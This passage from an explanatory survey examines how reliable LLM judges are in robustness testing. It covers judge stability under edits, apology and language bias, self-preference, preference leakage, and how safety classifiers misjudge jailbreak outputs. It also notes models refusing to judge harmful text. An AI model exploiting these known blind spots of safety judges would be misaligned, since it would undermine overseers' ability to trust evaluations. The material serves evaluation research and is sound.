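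The first row is the baseline for the others. On HarmBench, the judges did 12 points worse after layout edits than on unedited answers, so layout may well have caused some errors. On PERSUADE, they did slightly better after layout edits than with no edit, so the low score there is not good evidence that layout confused them. The percentages measure how often the judge gives the expected score, not how often its score changes. A judge that gives an essay 4 points before and after every edit is stable, but it fails each time if the expected score is 3.

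The judges were less reliable on PERSUADE's six-level scale. Their averages across all tests ranged from 37% to 53% on PERSUADE, compared with 61–74% on HarmBench and 63–79% on FORTRESS. Part of this gap arises because a random guess is right half of the time with two options but only a sixth of the time with six. For most combinations of judge and test on PERSUADE, the average error was 1 point or less, which often makes no difference to a pass-or-fail verdict unless the essay is near the cut-off.

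*JudgeSense* (2026) uses a measure that avoids this problem, and it supports the conclusion that graded scores are more fragile. It measures how often 25 judges repeat their verdicts when the request is reworded and compares that with how often they repeat them when nothing changes. Rewording reduced agreement by 0.181 on the task with a graded scale and by at most 0.057 on the other three. The shop should therefore ask the judge whether an answer mentions the receipt, yes or no, instead of asking for a score out of 6.

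When the edit reversed the correct verdict on FORTRESS, the judges gave the new verdict only half of the time (last row of the table). The best judge did so 70% of the time and the worst 30%. This is the worst result in the table for robustness testing, because a judge that overlooks a reversal of meaning will also miss real failures.

The harness also covers agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. The researchers edited records of agents from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, so that the agent's behaviour either violated the rubric or complied with it. They used Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet 4.5, whose scores often contradicted its written reasoning.

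| Judge | Violations recognised | Corrected records passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both 81% accurate overall, but Claude missed more violations and Gemini raised more false alarms. A tester who mainly wants to avoid missing violations would choose Gemini.

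Each test used only sixteen agent records or ten answers, although the HarmBench percentages imply fifteen. With ten answers, a judge's result could easily be off by 30 points, and averaging four judges helps little because they all scored the same answers. The results can't show which judge is best, and Dev, Sloan and colleagues call them preliminary. But no judge did well on every test, and the cheapest, Llama 4 Maverick, had the highest average on both HarmBench and FORTRESS.

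### Stable judges that miss changes of meaning

Chen and colleagues made the same comparison with more items, and had people confirm which edits changed the meaning. They define two measures for a judge *J*, an answer *x* and its edited version *x*′:

- *S* is the probability that *J*(*x*) = *J*(*x*′) when the edit is harmless.
- *R* is the probability that *J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*x*′) when the edit changes the correct verdict.

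A tester needs both, because a judge that gives every answer the same verdict has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0.

Seven judges rated whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. On average, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319. Layout edits changed 2.9% of verdicts, and tone edits changed 5.3%. These figures are low partly because the researchers chose each judge's cut-off so that it kept at least 90% of its verdicts after harmless edits. With the same cut-offs, the judges missed about two thirds of the real changes. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an *R* of 0.561.

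One of the edits deleted a condition from a claim, much as answer C omits the receipt requirement from the shop's returns policy. The judges detected the deletion 38% of the time. A rubric that names the receipt should make the shop's judge more sensitive, since the judge no longer has to infer which omissions matter. But if the shop checks only whether harmless rewording leaves the verdict unchanged, it could choose a judge that rarely detects any change.

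### Tone

If a typo makes a customer's request less clear, the assistant may apologise before it answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that an apology can strongly affect judges that compare the safety of two answers. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that "chemtrails" are real, and the answer supplies them. The edited version first apologises and says the chatbot cannot respond, then supplies the same tweets. The two answers are equally unsafe, so the judge should call a tie.

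The researchers took the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the apologetic version and subtracted the share in which it preferred the original. The difference was 97 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Command R preferred the original more often, at −49, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral, at −2. Other additions usually had smaller effects. Seven of the 11 judges tended to prefer the original to a longer rewording, and most tended to prefer it to a version with a made-up source.

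Apologies mattered less when the two answers came from different models. Adding an apology to each of a model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points. A robustness test is closer to the first experiment because its two answers are often nearly identical, so the larger effect found there is more relevant. But the judges were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, and the question was about safety, where apologies often accompany a refusal. A judge that checks for a 30-day limit and a receipt should be less likely to reward an apology. The shop can easily test this by adding apologies to some of its acceptable answers.

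Judges that agreed more with human raters were not reliably less sensitive to such additions. If most of the safe answers in a labelled sample contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by responding to the apology alone.

### Language

Some robustness tests translate the question or mix two languages within it, as many customers do. The answers may then be in different languages, and the judge may not treat these equally. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. For each question, the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, with instructions to ignore the language of the answers.

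When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than chance. The gaps between languages were larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics and engineering.

When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges favoured the English one if the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus 14B, a judge trained for several languages, usually favoured the other one.

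One possible explanation is that models prefer familiar text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it tends to be higher in languages less common in the model's training data. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9–16% of the variation in preference. Zhou and colleagues found that language still affected the verdict when perplexity was equal, most strongly for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

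The shop can avoid comparing answers in different languages by having the judge check each answer separately against the returns policy, but this does not make the judge equally accurate in every language. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 3% in both English and Swahili, and the judge detects 90% of failures in both. If the judge passes 98% of acceptable answers in English but only 90% in Swahili, it will report failure rates of 4.6% and 12.4%. If the highest failure rate allowed is 5%, the assistant passes in English and fails in Swahili, although it works equally well in both. To detect this error, the shop needs Swahili speakers to label some of the Swahili answers.

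## Self-preference: when the judge rates its own outputs

The shop could conveniently use one model for both jobs, building its assistant on GPT-5 and having GPT-5 judge the answers, but this risks self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the higher rating.

### Separating bias from quality

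The naive measure is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer over another model's. A better measure subtracts the share in which its own answer really is better:

bias = (share of own answers picked) − (share of own answers that are better).

Suppose two judges each compare 100 of their own answers with another model's:

| | Picks its own answer | Its own answer is better | Difference |
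|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Judge 2 | 55 | 40 | 15 |

Judge 1 looks more biased by the naive measure, but nearly all of its preference is justified. Judge 2 has the real problem.

To fill in the middle column, researchers need human labels, questions with checkable answers, or judges that wrote neither answer. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used judges that wrote neither answer: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, these reference judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, and Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time. Measured against the reference judges, Qwen if anything underrated itself, although comparing it only with Llama would suggest a slight self-preference.

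### Early findings

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person. In one test the model had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and all three models tended to prefer their own.

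The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. Across the trained models, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove it. They also had no human ratings to show which summaries were better.

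*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared judges with people, using votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates, 0.52, was the highest bias score among eight models.

The subtraction used above gives a much smaller figure for the same data. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), and people picked it in 1,960 (87.6%), a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

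Mistakes in the human labels can also inflate the score of 0.52. Suppose GPT-4's answer was really better in 97% of pairs, and people picked the worse answer 10% of the time. People would then prefer GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of pairs, which matches the observed rate, but most of GPT-4's apparent losses would be labelling mistakes. A judge that was always right would agree with people on only 22% of those losses and get a bias score of 0.78. When one model nearly always wins, a high score therefore doesn't show whether the judge is biased or the labels are noisy.

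Wataoka and colleagues also proposed that models favour their own text because it is predictable to them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, which means the model finds it easy to predict. This explanation doesn't require the model to recognise the text as its own. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, whether or not the model had written it. They couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, which had the highest bias score, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

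### The dispute over its size

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to measure how much self-preference remains after accounting for answer quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that this remaining preference depended heavily on the judge's size. When they paired Qwen2.5 models with Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest Qwen model picked its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the reference judges picked those answers. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap was 2.1 points.

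The second figure is too small to interpret. In a check on 100 questions, the reference judges gave one model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%, but the judges and people agreed on only 74 of the individual verdicts.

The first figure is large, but it may not reflect self-preference. Suppose a tiny model's answers are better than its opponent's in only 8% of cases, and it judges at random. It will pick its own answer half of the time, which gives a "bias" of 42 points. Subtracting the share of cases in which a model's answers are better corrects for how well it writes, but also makes a bad judge's mistakes look like self-preference.

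Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming whose answers a program can check. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

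These figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. If its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all of those and in three of the other four, it is right in 96 of the 99 pairs where it prefers itself. Three mistakes hardly matter when ranking models, but a robustness test is meant to find the few wrong answers, so the 86% is the more relevant figure.

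Even that figure doesn't prove self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be poor at judging other people's solutions to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. The measure of self-preference is then

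Δ = *s*(own bad answer) − *s*(another model's bad answer),

where *s* is the probability that the judge picks the bad answer over the same better one. If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be equal.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this control, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance. But the average hides large differences:

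| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own bad answer | Excess over another model's bad answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points | 1,476 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
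| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

The first row shows the result expected from a judge that picks at random. The last row comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment in which GPT-5 decided which summaries were better, and there the effect reversed. But in three of the four rows for the largest open models, about a third of the original figure remained. Testers are more likely to use a large model as a judge, so the 10.4% probably understates the problem they face, though the samples are small.

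Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned step by step first. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, reasoning helped in some cases but increased self-preference in several Qwen models.

Judges can also be biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it picked a given answer when other models had written both answers. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to zero. The scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

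A judge can score near zero in this study because it is inconsistent rather than fair. Llama 3.2 3B, which scored −0.001, hardly ever gave a consistent verdict. It picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs and was just as unlikely to pick a given answer by another model.

High scores are ambiguous too. If every judge favors LongCat's style, LongCat will often pick its own answers for the same reason the other judges do. Detecting a special preference for its own text requires comparing its verdicts on that text with those of other judges.

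Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, made this comparison with data that Laurito and colleagues had published in 2025. Five models had each written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same five then chose between each description and one written by a person. Żatuchin modelled the share of trials in which model *j* chose model *i*'s text as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ* (added only when *i* = *j*).

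Here *μ* is the general level, *a* is the appeal of the writer's text to every model, *b* is the choosing model's general preference for model-written text, and *γ* is its extra preference for its own text.

Żatuchin estimated *γ* at 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and so detected no preference for a model's own text. The models' shared preference was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose them in only 36%.

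This doesn't rule out a small effect, because the study could not reliably detect a premium below about 3.4 points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose between descriptions rather than answers to questions. Żatuchin also discloses a business interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

A preference shared by all models helps explain why the studies disagree. If all models rate a certain style higher than people do, a comparison with human votes counts that difference as self-preference, but a comparison with other models' verdicts cancels it out because those models share the preference. Studies that use models as the reference can therefore report a small bias even when every judge overrates the answer.

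This bias matters to the shop whenever it compares its assistant's answers with replies written by staff. Using a judge from another company may not correct the bias, because both companies' models may share it.

Telling the judge which model wrote an answer creates a separate risk of bias. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels showing which model wrote each summary, in one of two datasets GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. Żatuchin reports that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that such labels shift scores even after most of the ordinary self-preference has disappeared. The shop can easily avoid this risk by removing model names from the judge's prompt.

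### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a system that learned from the judge's own answers. Suppose the shop wants a cheap assistant, so it has GPT-4o write thousands of replies and trains a small open model to imitate them. If GPT-4o then judges the small model, it is rating imitations of its own replies. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the problem that name and measured it.

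In one study, researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B, a small model, on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o and another on 30,000 answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two student models then answered the same questions, and GPT-4o and Gemini each judged which student did better. Since both judges saw the same answers, the quality of the answers can't explain why the judges disagreed.

To compute the preference leakage score, Li and colleagues take the amount by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student, and divide it by that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the result is 10/50, or 20%. They then average the results for the two students.

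| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

If a student's average win rate is 50%, a score of 23.6% means that one judge gives it a win rate of 62% and the other gives it 38%. The score depends on the models, though, and was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It measures only how far the two judges disagree, so it can't show which one is biased.

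Training student models to imitate the judge's answers caused far more leakage than other ways of using them. The leakage score was 5.2% when student models learned from the judges' preferences between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when the student model only saw four sample answers in its prompt. A developer who puts a few GPT-4o replies in an assistant's prompt therefore has less to worry about than one who trains a model on thousands of them. Mixing in other training data reduced the leakage in proportion, but there was no safe threshold.

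The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. A small trained classifier could tell three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain identifiable differences. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting habits instead lowered it to 9.8%. This fits a preference for a familiar style better than recognition. Chen, Wang and colleagues likewise found that putting both models' answers into one style cut the bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

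Models from one family also share much of their training, even without imitating each other directly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested judges that never scored their own outputs and, according to Żatuchin, found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for models from the judge's family. Replacing GPT-5 with a smaller GPT model as the judge may therefore leave some of the bias.

### Self-preference under a rubric

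The shop's best defence so far has been a rubric with yes-or-no points, such as whether the answer mentions the receipt. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested how much self-preference remains with rubrics, using 12 models as both writers and judges.

The measure covers only requirements that an answer failed, and is based on how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. It divides the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated model families. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of the failures in its own answers and 10% of those in the others, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all answers has a ratio of 1.

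One set of requirements came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as not using commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of these ratios were not reliably different from 1. GPT-5's ratio, for example, was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53. Among the judges that Pombal and colleagues also tested in other formats, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than with a rubric.

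The results were more striking for computer code, where the judge had to decide whether a program would pass a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. This ratio makes the problem sound worse than it is, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all cases correctly. Its own failures may also have been harder to spot. When the researchers compared only programs of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in most groups and to zero in the easiest group.

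The third set, HealthBench, covers medical conversations and has no programmatic answer key, so the majority vote of five judges served as the reference. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher than its usual leniency would explain, and the small Gemma 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The Llama models didn't favor their own answers. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy, and weaker for those about following instructions. It was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe something the answer should contain.

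These results are another reason to ask the shop's judge whether the answer mentions the receipt, rather than whether it communicates the conditions well or leaves something out. Combining judges from five families reduced self-preference on IFEval but did not eliminate it.

### What self-preference does to a robustness verdict

None of these studies ran a robustness test, so what follows is reasoning from their results. If the assistant's family resemblance to the judge earns both of its answers the same bonus *b*, a pairwise judge sees a difference of

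(*q*₁ + *b*) − (*q*₂ + *b*) = *q*₁ − *q*₂,

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the qualities of the answers to the clean and the misspelt question. The bonus cancels, so the shop can use a related judge to compare the two answers without this kind of bias.

That only works if the bonus is constant. Much of the bonus seems to come from style, and a typo in the prompt can change the assistant's style. If the answer to the clean prompt gets a bonus of 1 point and an equally good but chattier answer to the prompt with the typo gets 0.4, their scores differ by 0.6 points and the judge may report a false alarm.

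A constant bonus doesn't cancel when the judge checks each answer against a cut-off or a rubric. Suppose 40 of the 500 answers to misspelt questions are real failures, or 8%, and neither of two judges raises false alarms. An unrelated judge misses 30% of the failures. A related judge misses 45%, a ratio of 1.5:

| | Failures reported | Reported rate | Verdict at a threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
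| Unrelated judge | 28 | 5.6% | Fails |
| Related judge | 22 | 4.4% | Passes |

This complicates the earlier advice to score answers separately. The advice still holds, but following it makes the choice of judge more important.

Comparisons between systems have the same problem. If a rival assistant from another family also has 40 failures, the related judge may report failure rates of 4.4% for the first assistant and 5.6% for the rival. The shop would then wrongly conclude that the first assistant copes better with typos. A judge that disfavours its own answers, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Yang and colleagues' study, would instead favour the rival.

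A judge from the same family as the assistant may also share its blind spots, and no judging format cancels these out. Suppose a customer types "3o days", with the letter "o" instead of a zero, and the assistant reads it as 3 days. The judge may misread it the same way and pass the answer, even without any preference for its own style. Showing the judge the original, clean question prevents this particular mistake.

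The shop can test for the whole effect by having its staff label failures from its own assistant, which is built on the same family of models as the judge, and from an assistant built on another family. If the judge finds 90% of the failures in the other assistant's answers but only 75% of those in the shop's own, the shop should use a different judge or correct the two failure rates separately.

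## How judges perform on the outputs that robustness tests produce

Testers usually check a judge on ordinary answers and then use it on answers to misspelt, reworded or hostile inputs, and those answers can look quite different. If the shop's staff label 100 answers to clean questions, they learn how often the judge errs on answers of that kind. But a misspelt question may get an answer such as "Did you mean a lamp? If so, yes, within 30 days with the receipt." The judge may be worse at judging answers like this, and the staff could not tell from their 100 labels.

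A distribution shift is this kind of mismatch between the data used to check a system and the data it is later used on. It is especially harmful in a robustness test because the judge's extra errors all occur on the answers to perturbed inputs. If the judge wrongly fails more of the acceptable answers to misspelt questions than to clean ones, typos will seem to harm the assistant even when they only change the form of its answers, just as the Swahili answers seemed worse than the English ones.

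*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of the outputs in a dataset could raise a safety judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful outputs it misses, by up to 24 percentage points.

### Harmless perturbations

The most hand-checked evidence on harmless perturbations comes from the study behind the LLMORPH tool, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). The researchers collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them, such as swapping characters or replacing words with synonyms. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. Across 561,267 tests, the average failure rate was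 18%, with 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2.

LLMORPH compared the free-text answers using a text-similarity score instead of a prompted judge, so the study doesn't measure how accurate judges are. It does show which outputs cause trouble when a program compares two answers.

The three researchers divided a sample of the reported failures among themselves, checked it by hand, and found that only about 62% were real. (They give the sample's size as 937 in one place and 967 in another.) This figure can't be multiplied by the reported failure rate of 18% to get a true rate of 11%, because the researchers drew three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how many it had produced. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so a sample drawn in proportion to the number of failures could give a very different average.

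The calculation would also leave out missed failures. Cho and colleagues chose a cut-off for the similarity score that kept 75% of the real failures in their preliminary data, knowing that it would miss the rest. In about 27% of all tests, the answer to the original input was wrong but the two outputs still satisfied the relation, as would happen if the shop's assistant promised 60 days both times.

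The most common source of false alarms was the perturbation. One relation is meant to introduce a harmless misspelling, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Failing to answer that question reveals little weakness in a model. Other false alarms came from the way answers were compared. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity score failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. In the task of naming relations, 24% arose because both answers were correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

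A prompted judge should avoid many of the errors in comparing answers, since it can treat "unknown" and "the passage doesn't say" as equivalent. It can't repair a faulty perturbation. At best, if it sees both questions and its instructions allow the verdict, it can report that the perturbation changed the question's meaning.

Rerunning the tests doesn't remove these false alarms either. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of the false alarms caused by a faulty perturbation, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures. A tester who kept only the tests that failed every time would discard most of the real failures and keep nearly half of these false alarms. Reruns worked much better against false alarms caused by comparison errors, at most 11% of which recurred every time.

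### Near-chance verdicts on hostile inputs

Some robustness tests use jailbreak attacks, which are inputs written to make a model produce content it should refuse. The tester sends harmful requests in this form, and the judge classifies each output as harmful or harmless. The attack success rate is the share of requests that produce an output classified as harmful, so misclassifying harmless outputs can make the attack look stronger and the model less robust.

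*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that judges are close to useless for this purpose. The researchers describe three shifts between the outputs on which developers validate judges and the outputs that attacks produce:

- An attack can distort the text that the model writes.
- Each model has its own style, and a judge validated on one model may fail on another.
- Some subjects are harder to judge than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

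The researchers sent 100 of the 400 requests in the HarmBench test set to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods, one of which left the request unchanged. People then rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges built for safety, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

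The main comparison used 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pair of model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time. Many of the judges' results were close to 50%. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for outputs from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

A badly chosen cut-off can also cause poor accuracy, so the researchers calculated the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For JailJudge on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, which is too low for any cut-off to make the judge's scores very informative.

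These errors changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also found harmful. A full correction would also add back the harmful outputs that the judge missed. The attack that fell from first to last produces a very large number of outputs per request, and the usual rule counts a success if the judge flags any one of them, so the judge has many chances to flag a harmless output by mistake.

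The shop would have the same problem if it made 50 misspelt versions of each question and failed the question if the judge rejected any answer. If the judge passes 98% of acceptable answers and its errors are independent, a question whose 50 answers are all acceptable still has a 64% chance of failing (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

The researchers suggest collecting several flagged outputs per request before declaring that an attack succeeded. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, five flags mean a 71% chance that at least one of the outputs is harmful. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because if the judge misjudges one output for a request, it will probably misjudge others for the same request.

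Adding judges doesn't solve this. To measure how far the judges agreed on an output, the researchers used

*S* = 1 − *H*(*p*),

where *p* is the share of judges that call it harmful and *H* is the binary entropy, which is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0. For several requests the average score was close to 1, yet the judges consistently contradicted the human labels. The judges shared their mistakes, so a majority vote would have repeated them.

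The study produced two datasets. One of them, JudgeStressTest, has 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right. To check that these outputs are hard in general, the researchers picked outputs that the other three judges all got wrong and tested the fourth on them. The judges' accuracy on the full dataset was a little above 50%, but the fourth judge's accuracy on these outputs fell to as little as 17%, which would not have happened if the judges' errors were independent.

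ReliableBench, by contrast, keeps only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. Average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 57% for all 100 (or 53%, according to a figure caption). Part of this gain is probably an artefact, since picking the requests with the highest measured accuracy raises the average even if the differences between requests are random. Dropping requests also narrows what the test covers. If the shop dropped every question about receipts because its judge handled them badly, the remaining verdicts would be more accurate, but the test would no longer show whether typos make the assistant leave out the receipt.

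### What the near-chance figures describe

The coin-flip result applies to a much narrower set of outputs than the title suggests. People labelled only outputs that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This was reasonable because most attacks end in a plain refusal and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget, but it left out the easy cases.

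Suppose a test produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that every judge correctly marks as safe. StrongREJECT flags the other 1,000, and a second judge classifies 550 of those correctly. The second judge's accuracy is 55% on the flagged outputs and 95.5% on all 10,000. A developer could honestly report the higher figure and the researchers the lower one. The lower figure is more relevant to the attack success rate, which depends almost entirely on how the judge classifies the 1,000 difficult outputs.

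The selection also lowers the AUROC. StrongREJECT has removed most of the refusals, so even a perfect ability to separate refusals from detailed instructions raises a judge's AUROC only a little. Many of the remaining outputs are ones that StrongREJECT misjudged, and judges with similar weaknesses will do especially badly on these. The researchers also found that outputs from later stages of an attack were no more harmful than earlier ones, probably, they say, because the filter had already removed most refusals.

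The study did not measure how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, so it can show that false alarms inflate success rates but not whether the misses lower them by as much.

The labels may also account for some of the disagreement. Raters judged whether the model complied, not whether the result would work, so they counted a malicious program as harmful even if it could not run. They also counted answers that complied only partly and with heavy caveats. A judge that looks for usable harm would disagree with these labels even if it read the output correctly.

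All four judges were specialised models, and the HarmBench classifier is built on Llama 2, which dates from 2023. The study left out proprietary models, partly because submitting harmful requests for judgment often got accounts suspended.

The preprint is also inconsistent about how common false alarms were. It lists 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse, as does the statement that outputs become rarer as the rating rises from 1 to 5. Nearly four in five of the labelled flags were false alarms if the counts are right, but only about one in five if the percentages are. One passage gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642, which is also the total in the ICML conference abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

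### Higher accuracy in other tests

Judges have done much better on similar material in other studies. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier on outputs from ten experiments, including four chosen because their automatic labels looked questionable. The classifier agreed with people on 82% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.64. This sample was not filtered to keep only flagged outputs, which may explain much of the difference.

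Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, started with 37 general-purpose models and five designs for the judge's prompt. They measured performance by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is high only if the judge finds most failures and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.96.

That score averages eight kinds of task, some far easier than judging an attack, such as deciding whether two short statements mean the same thing. Only 34 of the 534 cases involved jailbreak attacks, and one person wrote all the labels. The comparison with specialised models is more useful here. Four safety filters and one model trained as a judge all did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, and the ShieldGemma filters did about as well as guessing. The filters had trouble with criteria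 outside their training, such as harm to a brand. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were also specialised, so a capable general-purpose judge might have done better on the same outputs.

Some general-purpose models, Llama 3.3 70B in particular, occasionally refused to judge harmful text. A content filter blocked so many inputs to three OpenAI reasoning models that Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude those models. A tester who leaves refused or blocked cases out of the results may be leaving out the worst failures.

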